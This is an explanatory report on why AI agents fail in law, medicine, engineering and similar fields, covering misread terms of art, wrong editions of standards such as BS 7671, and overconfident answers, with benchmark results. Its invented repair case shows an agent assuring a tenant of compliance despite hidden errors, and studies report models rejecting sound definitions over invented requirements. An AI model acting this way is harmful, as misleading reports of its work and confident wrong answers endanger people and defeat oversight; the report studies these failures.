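# How AI agents fail in specialist fields: misread terms, misapplied standards and answers beyond their knowledge

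## Agents, specialist knowledge and the case for a knowledge base

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, calling tools such as search, databases or other software. Developers build agents for law, medicine, finance, engineering and other fields that have their own vocabulary and published rules. The characteristic mistakes of agents in these fields are taking a specialist term in its everyday meaning, applying the wrong version of a rule, and answering confidently on matters beyond the model's knowledge. The usual explanation is that agents lack an organised body of knowledge about the field, and the usual remedies are to supply that knowledge or train the model on it.

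An invented case shows how these mistakes can combine. A property company in England uses an agent to turn surveyors' notes into work orders. One note asks for a new 32-amp socket on a workshop's "low-voltage supply". In everyday use, "low voltage" suggests something like garden lights, which run at 12 or 24 volts and are harmless to touch. In British wiring practice it means above 50 and up to 1,000 volts of alternating current, which includes the 230-volt mains. The agent assumes the everyday meaning and assigns the job to a general handyman, with no instruction to cut the power first. It then searches the company's files for the national wiring rules, BS 7671, and finds the seventeenth edition, from 2008. That edition required a residual current device, which cuts the supply when current leaks to earth, on ordinary sockets rated up to 20 amps. The eighteenth edition, from 2018, raised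 the limit to 32 amps, so the agent wrongly leaves the device off the parts list. It orders everything else, books the handyman and tells the tenant that the work will comply with BS 7671, in a message that gives no sign of either mistake.

### What an agent has to work with

"Low voltage" is here a term of art, a word or phrase whose fixed meaning in a profession may differ from its everyday meaning. BS 7671 is a standard, a published document of requirements or definitions that a profession or industry works to, issued in dated editions. Some terms have their special meaning only inside one document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A reader who sees only that clause cannot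 tell that it does not cover a confusingly similar name outside the list.

Real agents make errors similar to the invented one. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of how to improve agents' instructions, describes an agent that confused Eulerian circuits, which use every edge of a network, with Hamiltonian circuits, which visit every node. Its mathematics was valid, but it solved the wrong problem. In another log, an agent took a p-value of 0.04 to mean a 4% chance that the result was wrong, a common lay misreading of the term.

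How such a slip spreads depends on how an agent works. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, divide an agent into a brain (the language model), perception (what comes in) and action (what goes out, including calls to tools). Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe the same structure as a loop. Each turn starts from the goal $g$ and a belief state $b_t$, the agent's current picture of its situation. The model forms a plan, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, and turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The action changes something in the world, the agent observes the change and records it in memory, and the belief state becomes $b_{t+1}$. In the repair case, "this is a 12-volt job" enters the belief state early, and the choice of worker and the missing instruction about the power both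 follow from it.

The knowledge in this loop comes from two places. Stored knowledge is what a model can recall from its training without looking anything up; supplied knowledge is what it receives while it works, in its instructions, through search or through tools. The literature calls the stored kind parametric, because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A formula from Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, makes the division visible:

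$$y = M(x, R(x, K); \theta)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the request, $K$ an outside collection of knowledge, and $R(x, K)$ what a search of $K$ returns for $x$. The parameters, $\theta$, hold the model's stored knowledge and do not change while it works. Everything before the semicolon is supplied to the model. The agent in the repair case took its reading of "low voltage" from $\theta$ and the seventeenth edition from $K$, so one error came from each source.

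A knowledge base is a maintained collection of a field's or organisation's knowledge that an agent can consult. A folder that holds the 2008 rules without marking them as out of date doesn't qualify, because nobody maintains it. The contents may be running text, or they may be structured into explicit fields, relations or rules, as in a glossary or a database. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, treats access to such a collection as a distinct stage of development. At the lowest level in its scheme, an agent has only the text in front of it, which it loses when the task ends. At the next level, the agent can consult an outside store but still hasn't learned anything from it, and the quality of the store and of the search limits what the agent can do.

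A knowledge base built from documents will lack expertise that is hard to write down. Tang and colleagues mention an experienced engineer's intuition about a failing machine and a doctor's ability to adjust a diagnosis to a patient's emotions.

### Three faults behind one wrong answer

The property company cannot tell from the work order why its agent took "low voltage" to mean 12 volts, because three different faults could have produced that order.

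The model may have lacked the knowledge, perhaps because its training included too little British wiring text to fix the technical sense, and nobody supplied a definition. Or it may have had the knowledge but failed to apply it. In that case, the same model gives the right range when asked directly what BS 7671 means by low voltage, but did not use that knowledge when reading the surveyor's note. It may also have failed to notice that it lacked the knowledge. This failure usually comes on top of missing knowledge and causes much of the damage. An agent that notices it has no reliable definition can look for one, ask the surveyor or decline to issue the order, just as a new employee would ask a colleague about a term they didn't recognise. Researchers call declining or asking for clarification "abstention". They call the line between what a model can and cannot answer correctly from a given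 source its "knowledge boundary".

Each fault needs a different repair, but a count of right and wrong answers cannot tell them apart. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot reach, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce it when shown the passage that preceded it in the original text. It counts as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (which club hosted the band's first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. Allowing those steps recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. The results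 show that missing and unreached knowledge can be measured separately, but because the test used encyclopaedia facts, they do not show how much wiring practice or contract law a model stores. In this report, knowledge that a model holds but does not use counts as wrongly applied.

Wu and Xiao make a different distinction, between following a definition and recognising that one is missing. They used 1,244 questions whose instructions give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them. Without the redefinition, it used the usual meaning on about 98%, as anyone would who had not seen it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%. The same wrong answer can therefore come from a missing definition in one model and from failure to follow a given definition in the other. A glossary entry would help the first model far more reliably than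 the second.

An agent's failure to notice something is easiest to see when it could have looked further. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents on company records, includes two questions in which nothing marks the record the company relies on. One requires the agent to notice that a project stopped changing on a particular day, and the other that only one proposal's price guarantee covered the signing date. Twelve agents gave only one correct answer in 72 runs on these questions. The four strongest made fewer tool calls on them than on any other question and never abstained, which is consistent with stopping once they found a plausible value in the first record.

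Even close studies of agent failures can confuse a lack of knowledge with a failure to use it. *DataSage* (2025) describes a data-analysis agent that misread a drop in business activity because it did not connect the drop with the Chinese Spring Festival. The paper attributes this to missing domain knowledge, but under a heading about knowledge that agents underuse. Any large language model can explain what the Spring Festival is and roughly when it falls, so the agent more likely failed to apply that knowledge to the figures. The paper also lists definitions of business measures and industry-specific thresholds. An agent is more likely to lack these, since many exist only inside a company or a trade.

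### The common explanation

*KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) states the usual account plainly: agents do well on general tasks but badly on medical, legal and financial ones, and the "primary cause" is a lack of domain-specific knowledge. Spelled out, this argument has five premises.

1. **Stored knowledge of many specialisms is thin, dated or mixed with lay usage.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models*, call it "broad but shallow". Training text is mostly general, much professional material is confidential, and whatever the model did absorb stops at the date of its training data while standards go on changing.

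2. **The model fills the gap with a plausible general reading.** A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and where specialist usage is rare in its training the everyday sense is the likely one. The result can be a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, in fluent professional prose.

3. **The model seldom notices the gap or says so.** A wrong answer arrives in the same tone as a right one, with no request for a definition and no warning that the edition might be old.

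4. **In an agent the error passes into later steps and actions.** Lin and colleagues contrast the single wrong response of a chatbot with agent errors that start in an intermediate step and "propagate and accumulate over time". By the end the agent may have placed an order or changed a record.

5. **Structured knowledge or specialised training repairs the fault.** Give the agent the field's definitions, rules and current documents, or train the model further on the field's texts and tasks, and the plausible general reading gives way to the correct one.

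The first three premises explain how a wrong answer comes about, the fourth explains why it does more harm in an agent than in a conversation, and the fifth is a claim about the remedy. That remedy depends heavily on premise 1. Supplying knowledge is the obvious answer if the agent fails because it lacks that knowledge, but it may change little if the agent already has the knowledge and misapplies it. An agent that does not notice what it lacks may never open the knowledge base. Someone could also accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, because the supplied material may itself be wrong, as the 2008 wiring rules were in the repair case.

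Premise 5 covers several different techniques. Song and colleagues sort them into four groups: searching an outside source while the model works, retraining some or all of the model's parameters, adding small trained modules to an otherwise fixed model, and writing better prompts. Search makes knowledge easy to update but depends on what the search finds. Retraining avoids the need to search during use, but it has to be repeated when the field changes and can make a model lose earlier knowledge. Better prompts add little new knowledge and mainly draw out what the model already stores, so they help more with misapplied knowledge than with missing knowledge.

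### Where the explanation comes from

Early AI researchers tried to give machines explicit expert knowledge by writing it down as logical rules for a program to reason over. Expert systems are the classic example. Language models instead learn from text and hold what they learn implicitly.

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the case early and in full in *Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive*. They define domain specialisation as customising a general model with a field's data and knowledge, towards the field's objectives and within its constraints. They argue that training text over-represents popular topics and under-represents specialist ones, while new discoveries, regulations and practices keep appearing after training ends. They connect the problem to the remedy by tracing inconsistent but plausible answers to the design of the models, which predict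 likely words "rather than providing a definitive answer based on a structured knowledge base".

Ling and colleagues sort the remedies by how much access a user has to the model. A user with no access to the model's internals can attach outside knowledge or tools. With partial access, such as to the probabilities the model gives to its words, the user can also tune prompts to draw out what the model stores. Full access allows the user to train the model further. According to the survey, ChatGPT could handle only 4,097 tokens (word fragments) at once at the time, so a long standard would not have fitted into a single request.

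Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026) present the current form of the explanation in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, a review of 184 papers and other works that covers all three faults. They repeat much of the 2023 account. Specialist data is scarce in training, a system used in manufacturing may miss recent changes in production standards, and a model can misread a word with several meanings if it lacks context or domain knowledge. They also write that many models fail to detect their own uncertainty, which they again attribute to a lack of domain-specific understanding. Even models that have the relevant knowledge, they add, often struggle to apply it when a prompt is ambiguous. They recommend outside knowledge to address both ambiguity and gaps in training data, and safeguards designed for the particular field to address undetected uncertainty.

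## Misreading specialist terms

An agent misreads a term when it answers or acts on a different meaning from the one the writer's profession or document gives that term. In the repair case, for example, the agent took "low voltage" to mean 12 volts. There are several kinds of misreading, which differ mainly in how much warning the text gives.

Some terms are used only within a profession. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, mention "hydromyelia", a widening of the canal inside the spinal cord. A model whose training data lacked the word has to guess its meaning, but the word at least looks unfamiliar. Technical senses of everyday words are harder to spot. Keng and Sun's example is "tears", which in a medical note can mean ruptures in muscle tissue.

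Related terms are also easy to confuse. Many people use "fault", "failure" and "error" interchangeably, but the glossary IEEE 610.12, as quoted in the software company Squoring's documentation, distinguishes them. A human mistake puts a fault into a program, the fault results in a failure, and the error is the amount by which the result is wrong. If a programmer types the wrong tax rate and a customer is overcharged £40, the rate in the code is the fault, the wrong invoice is the failure and the £40 is the error. An agent that counts faults when a client asked about failures will include defects that have never affected anyone.

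A reader can understand the right concept but drop a qualifier that limits it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) gives the example of "conversational", which in software describes a system where the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. Without the words "between the user and the system", the definition would also include two programs exchanging messages in plain English.

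An abbreviation can have several meanings in the same set of documents. "MR" in a clinical note may mean "mister", mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve) or a modified-release drug. Human readers get these wrong too. According to *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, 9 to 12% of physicians in Malaysia had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments because they misinterpreted abbreviations. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested the old LLaMA models on "PAC", which can mean premature atrial contraction (an early heartbeat) or, more rarely, post-anaesthesia care. The smallest model was right 72% of the time on the common meaning and 60% on the rare one. The largest reached 98% and 89%, which suggests that the smallest model lacked knowledge.

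### 4,618 definitions, correct and altered

Ejaz and colleagues tested whether models can tell a correct definition from a subtly wrong one, using ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a standard that collects software engineering vocabulary from 141 other standards. They expected models to accept nearly all the correct definitions, since the standard was probably in the training data, but also to accept many of the wrong ones, since people on the web use the same terms loosely. The assumption about training data is reasonable because BSI's *systems and software engineering vocabulary* describes a public database of these definitions, which anyone may copy with attribution.

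A program produced the wrong definitions in one of two ways. It first tried to delete exactly one phrase that qualified the core of the sentence, using a grammar parser that looked for prepositional phrases first. For example, deleting "of a neural network" from the standard's definition of a hyperparameter left "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained". The program did not leave dangling prepositions or shorten definitions that were already under five words.

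Where deletion failed, the program replaced nouns and technical adjectives such as "static" with related words, or exchanged pairs such as "source" and "target". It found related words using GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives words with related meanings similar lists. A replacement needed a similarity of 0.55 to 0.70 to the original, because closer words were often synonyms and more distant ones were obviously wrong. In the definition of an ontology, for example, the program changed "terms" to "relation" and "a domain of knowledge" to "a domain of aspects".

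Deletion produced 2,678 altered definitions and swapping produced 1,940. Ejaz and colleagues dropped the 763 entries that neither method could alter, which left 4,618 correct definitions and as many altered ones. Each model received one definition at a time, answered true or false, and explained its answer. GPT-5.2 took the test twice, once with reasoning, a mode in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and once without.

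Because a model can do well on one half of such a test simply by always giving the same answer, it helps to average the two halves. The result is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of correct definitions accepted} + \text{share of altered definitions rejected}}{2}$$

For Opus 4.6 this is (74.6 + 63.0) / 2 = 68.8%. A model that always answered "false", or guessed at random, would score 50%.

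| Configuration | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Shortened ones rejected | Word-swapped ones rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37.8% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 32.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 61.2% |
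| Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22.2% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 56.3% |

Both expectations were wrong. Five of the six configurations rejected most of the correct definitions and nearly all of the altered ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored best on the altered definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones, so it was mostly rejecting definitions whether or not they were correct.

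Balanced accuracy can give the same score to two models with opposite leanings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses the lower of the two rates that it averages, so a model that always answers the same way scores zero. On this measure, Opus 4.6 scores highest at 63.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 37.8%.

In signal detection theory, $d'$ tries to measure how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of item, independently of how readily the judge says "true". It converts each rate into a position on a normal curve and adds the two positions. The table's figures give a $d'$ of about 1.3 for both GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 1.0 for Opus 4.6. On this measure, Opus 4.6 is no better than the others at telling right from wrong, and it leads the table because it accepts more readily.

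Ejaz and colleagues also read 200 explanations from each configuration. When a model rejected a correct definition, its reason was a misreading or an invented requirement in 86 to 98% of the sampled cases for every configuration except GPT-5.2 with reasoning. That configuration's criticism was accurate but too strict in 62% of its sampled cases. By contrast, when Opus 4.6 accepted an altered definition, its explanation touched on the flaw and then excused it in 62% of the sampled cases.

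GPT-5.2 with reasoning missed an omission in a definition of standby redundancy because it knew the subject. The standard defines the term as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The program deleted those last four words, so the definition no longer specified what has to fail. GPT-5.2 restated it as a standby element that becomes active when the primary element fails, then marked it correct. The model had restored the missing phrase from its stored knowledge and judged the restored version. Opus 4.6 accepted the same altered definition. It also accepted a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, that was missing the phrase "to main storage", although the model's explanation described pages moving into main memory.

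In 78 cases, both reasoning configurations accepted an altered definition that at least one other configuration rejected. In the two examples above, the models clearly had the knowledge but failed to apply it to the text they were given.

### How much of the result comes from the test

In the question printed in their paper, Ejaz and colleagues ask whether "this technical definition" is correct and then give the definition, but they don't name the term or the field. They say they extracted only the text of each definition, so the models probably had to judge definitions without being told what was being defined.

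That would make some items impossible to judge. *ISO term 기준 결함->에러->고장*, a Korean web page that collects ISO definitions, lists at least five definitions of "fault". One is "manifestation of an error in software", and another is "situation that can cause errors to occur in an object". The first treats the error as the cause of the fault, and the second reverses this. An expert who saw either definition without the word "fault" couldn't tell whether it was right. Answering "false" would be defensible, and it would lower the acceptance of correct definitions in the way the table shows.

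Many of the shortened definitions are incomplete rather than false. For example, demand paging does move pages out of auxiliary storage only when a program needs them, although this description omits where the pages go. Ejaz and colleagues write that nothing in such a text is "technically wrong", so a person who accepted it would perhaps be lenient, but not ignorant. If only the word-swapped definitions count as wrong, the balanced accuracy of Opus 4.6 rises to 78.9%, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning reaches only 57.5%.

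The word-swapped definitions may be too easy. "A domain of aspects" sounds odd even to someone who has never heard of an ontology, so a model can reject it without knowing the term. Ejaz and colleagues inspected the replacement words by hand, but they do not report having experts check the finished definitions.

They also had no humans take the test. They asked whether models understand the vocabulary as experts do, but without experts' scores they had nothing to compare the models' scores with. They concede that people would struggle with omissions such as the one in "conversational".

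The true-or-false format could by itself make models lean towards rejection. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five older models passages from legal documents and asked them either to choose between two labels or to answer yes or no. In English, the yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" signals agreement. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also links the tendency more to the answer's format than to its content. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judging the sentiment of texts leaned towards "no" in two-way choices but showed no significant bias on a continuous scale. The format doesn't affect every model the same way, since other models lean strongly towards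 "yes", according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

Ejaz and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from text which terms occur together, without properly learning how the concepts relate. They mention a general bias towards rejection as an alternative, and they used a single wording. A fairer test of their explanation would name the term, show the correct definition beside the altered one, and ask which is right.

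The models had no access to search, so the study tested only their stored knowledge. An agent could look the term up in the public database, but the study doesn't show whether it would. The study appeared in July 2026, and by November Wu and Xiao were testing newer models, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra.

### A general model and its medical version

Further training on medical text may not correct a model's lay readings of specialist words. In September 2026, Keng and Sun compared a small general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version given further training on medical text. The medical version did worse on both of their tasks.

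Keng and Sun took their material from README, a collection of sentences from patients' health records in which experts had marked the terms that would be hard for a reader with no more than a seventh-grade education. They then compared each term's medical definition with its non-medical senses in Wiktionary. They counted a term as jargon if its medical meaning was far from all of those senses, and as ordinary if it was close to any of them.

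In the first task, each model read a sentence containing a term and had to choose the term's definition from five options. The four wrong options defined similar things, so the options for "aorta" included definitions of other large blood vessels. The general model answered 76.1% of 1,495 questions correctly and the medical model 74.1%. Guessing would give 20%. The models' 95% confidence intervals overlap (73.8 to 78.2% and 71.8 to 76.3%), so the difference could be due to chance.

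In the second task, the models had to classify whether a term was medical jargon in its sentence, meaning a layperson would probably not understand it. Half of the 2,990 items were jargon, so ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

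When the two models disagreed, the general model's mistakes were almost all jargon that it called ordinary (196 of 197 items), while the medical model's were almost all ordinary words that it called jargon (367 of 368). These counts exclude about a thousand items that both models got wrong. Across all its errors, the general model missed jargon about as often as it called ordinary words jargon.

The general model failed to flag "dressings" as jargon in a sentence about surgical drains and skin staples. Keng and Sun think the model defaulted to the culinary sense, but the answer "not jargon" doesn't show which sense it used. It might have read dressings as wound coverings and classed the word as one most patients know. The medical model's false alarms included "elevated", "consumption" and "vaccination". The answer key is debatable here, because all the supposedly ordinary words came from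 the experts' list of hard terms, and some seventh-graders may well need "vaccination" explained.

The medical model was also more confident when it was wrong. Keng and Sun measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They grouped answers by confidence and checked the accuracy of each group. The general model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly closely. The medical model's accuracy fell short of its confidence on both tasks, especially among its most confident answers, which a clinician would be most inclined to trust.

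To find out what the medical training had changed, Keng and Sun split each model's output into the contributions of its parts. These are 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 32 feed-forward blocks, which process the representation of each word. The model's scores for the possible answers are then a sum:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_j w_j \, (U \cdot C_j)$$

$C_j$ is the output of part $j$, $U$ turns that output into a score for each answer letter, and the weight $w_j$ is 1 unless someone changes it. On the definition task, the same four parts were among the top five in both models. Removing the 20 most accurate parts reduced both models' accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing random parts did less damage. On the jargon task, no small group of parts mattered as much.

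Keng and Sun then left every part as it was and adjusted only the weights. In the medical model, one attention head that pushed strongly towards "jargon" ended with a weight of about zero, and accuracy on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The model now labelled "tablet" and "addiction", which it had called jargon, as ordinary words. The same head had been among the most accurate on the definition task, so a part that helps a model define terms can also lead it to label too many words as terms. Adjusting the general model's weights lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 57.8%.

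They conclude that the medical training mostly strengthened parts of the model that were already sensitive to jargon and did not move the knowledge elsewhere. The method measures only each part's direct contribution to the answer, so it would miss changes that act through later parts. In the general model, nine parts did well on both medical and materials science jargon but less well on ordinary reading questions. Some recognition of specialist language therefore seems to exist before any specialised training.

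These results come from one pair of small models, and other tuned models may behave differently. UltraMedical's particular data and training methods could explain its scores as easily as medical training in general. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use.

### Familiar words with local meanings

Wu and Xiao measured more directly how often a model takes a specialist word in the wrong sense and gives a wrong answer because of it, which neither study so far shows. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using three kinds of term: common words with a new meaning, made-up words, and words in their usual meaning. The models then answered multiple-choice questions that depended on these terms, without seeing the definitions.

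GPT-6-astra was wrong on 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words, 12.7% of those about made-up words and 4.2% of those about words in their usual meaning. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the error rates were 44.2%, 25.3% and 14.8%. Both models made more errors on redefined words than on made-up ones, likely because they had to work out a made-up word from context, whereas a familiar word already had a meaning that fit the sentence well enough.

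The familiar meaning can interfere even when the model has the new definition. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes prompts that pair "doctor" with "forest" instead of its usual associate, "hospital". A model can give the requested answer and still assign extra probability to "hospital". In most of the word families tested, the interference was greater when the familiar association was stronger.

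Asking a model the same question again doesn't help much. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer each question ten more times with some randomness. It repeated 44% of its original errors on redefined common words identically all ten times, and 65% remained after a majority vote. Asking a different model may not help either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

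Wu and Xiao found the same problem in real contracts. One contract defines its "Term" as the period from the Signing Date to the End Date, and another clause requires insurance for the Term. GPT-5.6-terra chose the wrong period when it was given only the insurance clause, and the right one when it was also given the definition. Across 6,529 questions from 303 commercial contracts, they estimate that the model would get 13.2% wrong without the definitions.

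DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on the invented vocabulary clearly came from missing knowledge. The original definitions raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, while an explanation of the term that the model wrote from its own stored knowledge raised it only to 70.8%. In the standby redundancy case, by contrast, the model had the knowledge and didn't use it.

The contract figure is less reliable than the others because language models drafted the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions of each kind, both agreed with the key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract ones. An author then reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to depend on definitions, so the rates don't measure how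 often a lawyer's or trader's ordinary request would go wrong.

### What "biased interpretation" can mean

When people complain that an agent's reading of specialist language is "biased", they may mean how it interprets a word or how it judges someone else's use of the word.

An agent biased towards lay meanings takes "low voltage" to mean 12 volts. Making it prefer technical meanings, as is usually advised, can create the opposite bias. A tenant who writes that the hall lights are "low voltage" probably means that they are dim. In British wiring practice every mains light is low voltage, so an agent that insisted on the technical sense would conclude that nothing needed repair. UltraMedical's false alarms are a mild form of this bias, since it tended to treat ordinary words as specialist terms simply because they appeared in a clinical note.

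When an agent checks documents, a bias towards rejection will make it query sound definitions until its users stop reading the queries, and a bias towards acceptance will make it pass flawed ones. We can't infer much from either bias about how the same agent would read "low voltage" in a surveyor's note.

A test with only one kind of item can hide any of these biases or even reward them. If Ejaz and colleagues had used only altered definitions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning would have ranked first and Opus 4.6 last. With only correct definitions, they would have swapped places. Similarly, an agent that never considered a word's everyday meaning would get full marks on a word-sense test made up entirely of technical uses.

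## Misapplying industry standards

An agent misapplies a standard when it follows a requirement that is not in the standard or does not apply to the case. It can do this without misreading any terms. In the repair case, the agent understood the clause on residual current devices but took it from the 2008 edition of BS 7671.

### How a standard is built

Standards give some ordinary words specific meanings. Under the drafting rules of ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. In everyday English, "you should wear a helmet" is close to an order. An agent that reads "should" this way will report a breach when a company has only not followed a recommendation.

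An agent can misapply a standard by using the wrong edition, and the newest edition isn't always the right one. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) reports that Taiwan's health insurance authority made hospitals switch to ICD-10-CM, an American catalogue of diagnosis codes, in 2016, but adopted the 2014 edition. An agent that used the latest American release for a Taiwanese hospital would have been wrong. The year in a standard's title can also be misleading, since Hong Kong's *Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011* has a 2024 version. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) says that general models often mix up successive releases of telecom specifications, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure it.

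Like the contract clauses that depend on definitions elsewhere, a single clause of a standard rarely contains the whole rule. Kumar and colleagues found four kinds of reference in telecom specifications: to another clause in the same document, a clause in a different document, a whole document, and a figure.

Many limits in industry standards appear in tables, often with conditions attached. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a collection of 2,220 tables from mobile network specifications, 38.3% had footnotes that qualify or restrict the values, and 28.4% had multi-level headers. One table on satellite links gives a worst-case change in signal delay of 93 microseconds per second, but only a note underneath states that this assumes a device travelling at 1,200 km/h.

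Standards may also be scarce in training data. Many standards bodies charge for their documents and restrict copying, so a model may have learned a paid standard mainly from forum posts, course slides and old editions. This is plausible but poorly documented, because developers seldom disclose which documents they train on. It can't be the whole explanation, because models also recall tables badly from the telecom specifications, which anyone can download for free.

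### One clause, five wrong answers

Suppose an invented standard, K 210, covers escape routes in offices. Its 2015 edition contains these two clauses:

> **6.2** An escape corridor shall be at least 1,200 mm wide.
>
> **6.3** As an exception to 6.2, a corridor that serves no more than 60 people may have the lower width given in Table 4.

Table 4 allows a width of 900 mm for up to 30 people and 1,000 mm for 31 to 60. The 2023 edition keeps both clauses but raises the second width to 1,100 mm.

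An architect asks an agent how wide the corridor in a new office must be if it serves 45 people. The general rule gives 1,200 mm, the exception in the 2015 edition gives 1,000 mm, and the same exception in the 2023 edition gives 1,100 mm. If the 2023 edition is in force for the project, the answer is 1,100 mm. The agent can miss it in five ways:

| Error | What the agent does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
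| Wrong document | Uses K 180, which covers corridors in houses | 800 mm |
| Wrong edition | Uses the 2015 edition | 1,000 mm |
| Missed exception | Stops reading at clause 6.2 | 1,200 mm |
| Misread table | Uses the 2023 row for up to 30 people | 900 mm |
| Invented clause | Cites a "clause 6.7" on buildings with sprinklers, which does not exist | 850 mm |

Missing the exception only wastes floor space here, because a 1,200 mm corridor still complies. If the exception had been stricter than the rule, the same mistake would have produced an illegal corridor. Errors can also combine. An agent that answers 900 mm may have misread the table in either edition, so the architect cannot tell from the number alone what went wrong.

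The cause of an error matters as well as its type. An agent working from stored knowledge may answer 1,000 mm because most of the text it learned from predates 2023, which is a failure to recall the current standard. An agent that is given the whole 2023 edition and still stops at clause 6.2 has failed to apply the standard. A test can distinguish these failures only by controlling whether the model sees the text.

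### Answering from memory

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code without giving them its text, so the test mainly measures recall. Building codes differ between places, and the researchers note that a model trained on mainland Chinese rules may be of limited use in Hong Kong. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer, all registered in Hong Kong, corrected them. The researchers kept only questions that two experts considered valid, which left 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

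The models answered the multiple-choice questions twice, once with a prompt that named Hong Kong and its code and once with a prompt that named neither. Practising architects and fire engineers also rated the open answers of five configurations. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, not named | Open questions, mean accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
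| Grok-4 | 90.0% | 83.8% | not rated |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 89.3% | 86.0% | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 88.5% | 85.8% | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.3% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.8% | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 73.0% | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.0% | 60.8% | not rated |

Grok-4 may have searched the web, which would make its score less a measure of memory than the others.

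Naming the jurisdiction raised the scores of 12 of the 14 configurations, but never by more than 6.3 percentage points. Leaving it out should have lowered scores far more if the questions had depended heavily on local rules. One published question, about whether an office's escape route may pass through a locked storeroom containing paper and solvents, can be answered without knowing the Hong Kong code. The high multiple-choice scores therefore probably reflect a lot of general fire safety knowledge.

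Some open questions demand more precise recall. One describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door swings inward. A full answer requires the rule that doors serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

The experts assigned each open answer to a category with a fixed score:

- fully accurate (100)
- minor inaccuracy (90)
- a real but irrelevant clause (80)
- omission of critical information (60)
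- fabricated content (30)
- fundamental misunderstanding of the regulation (0)

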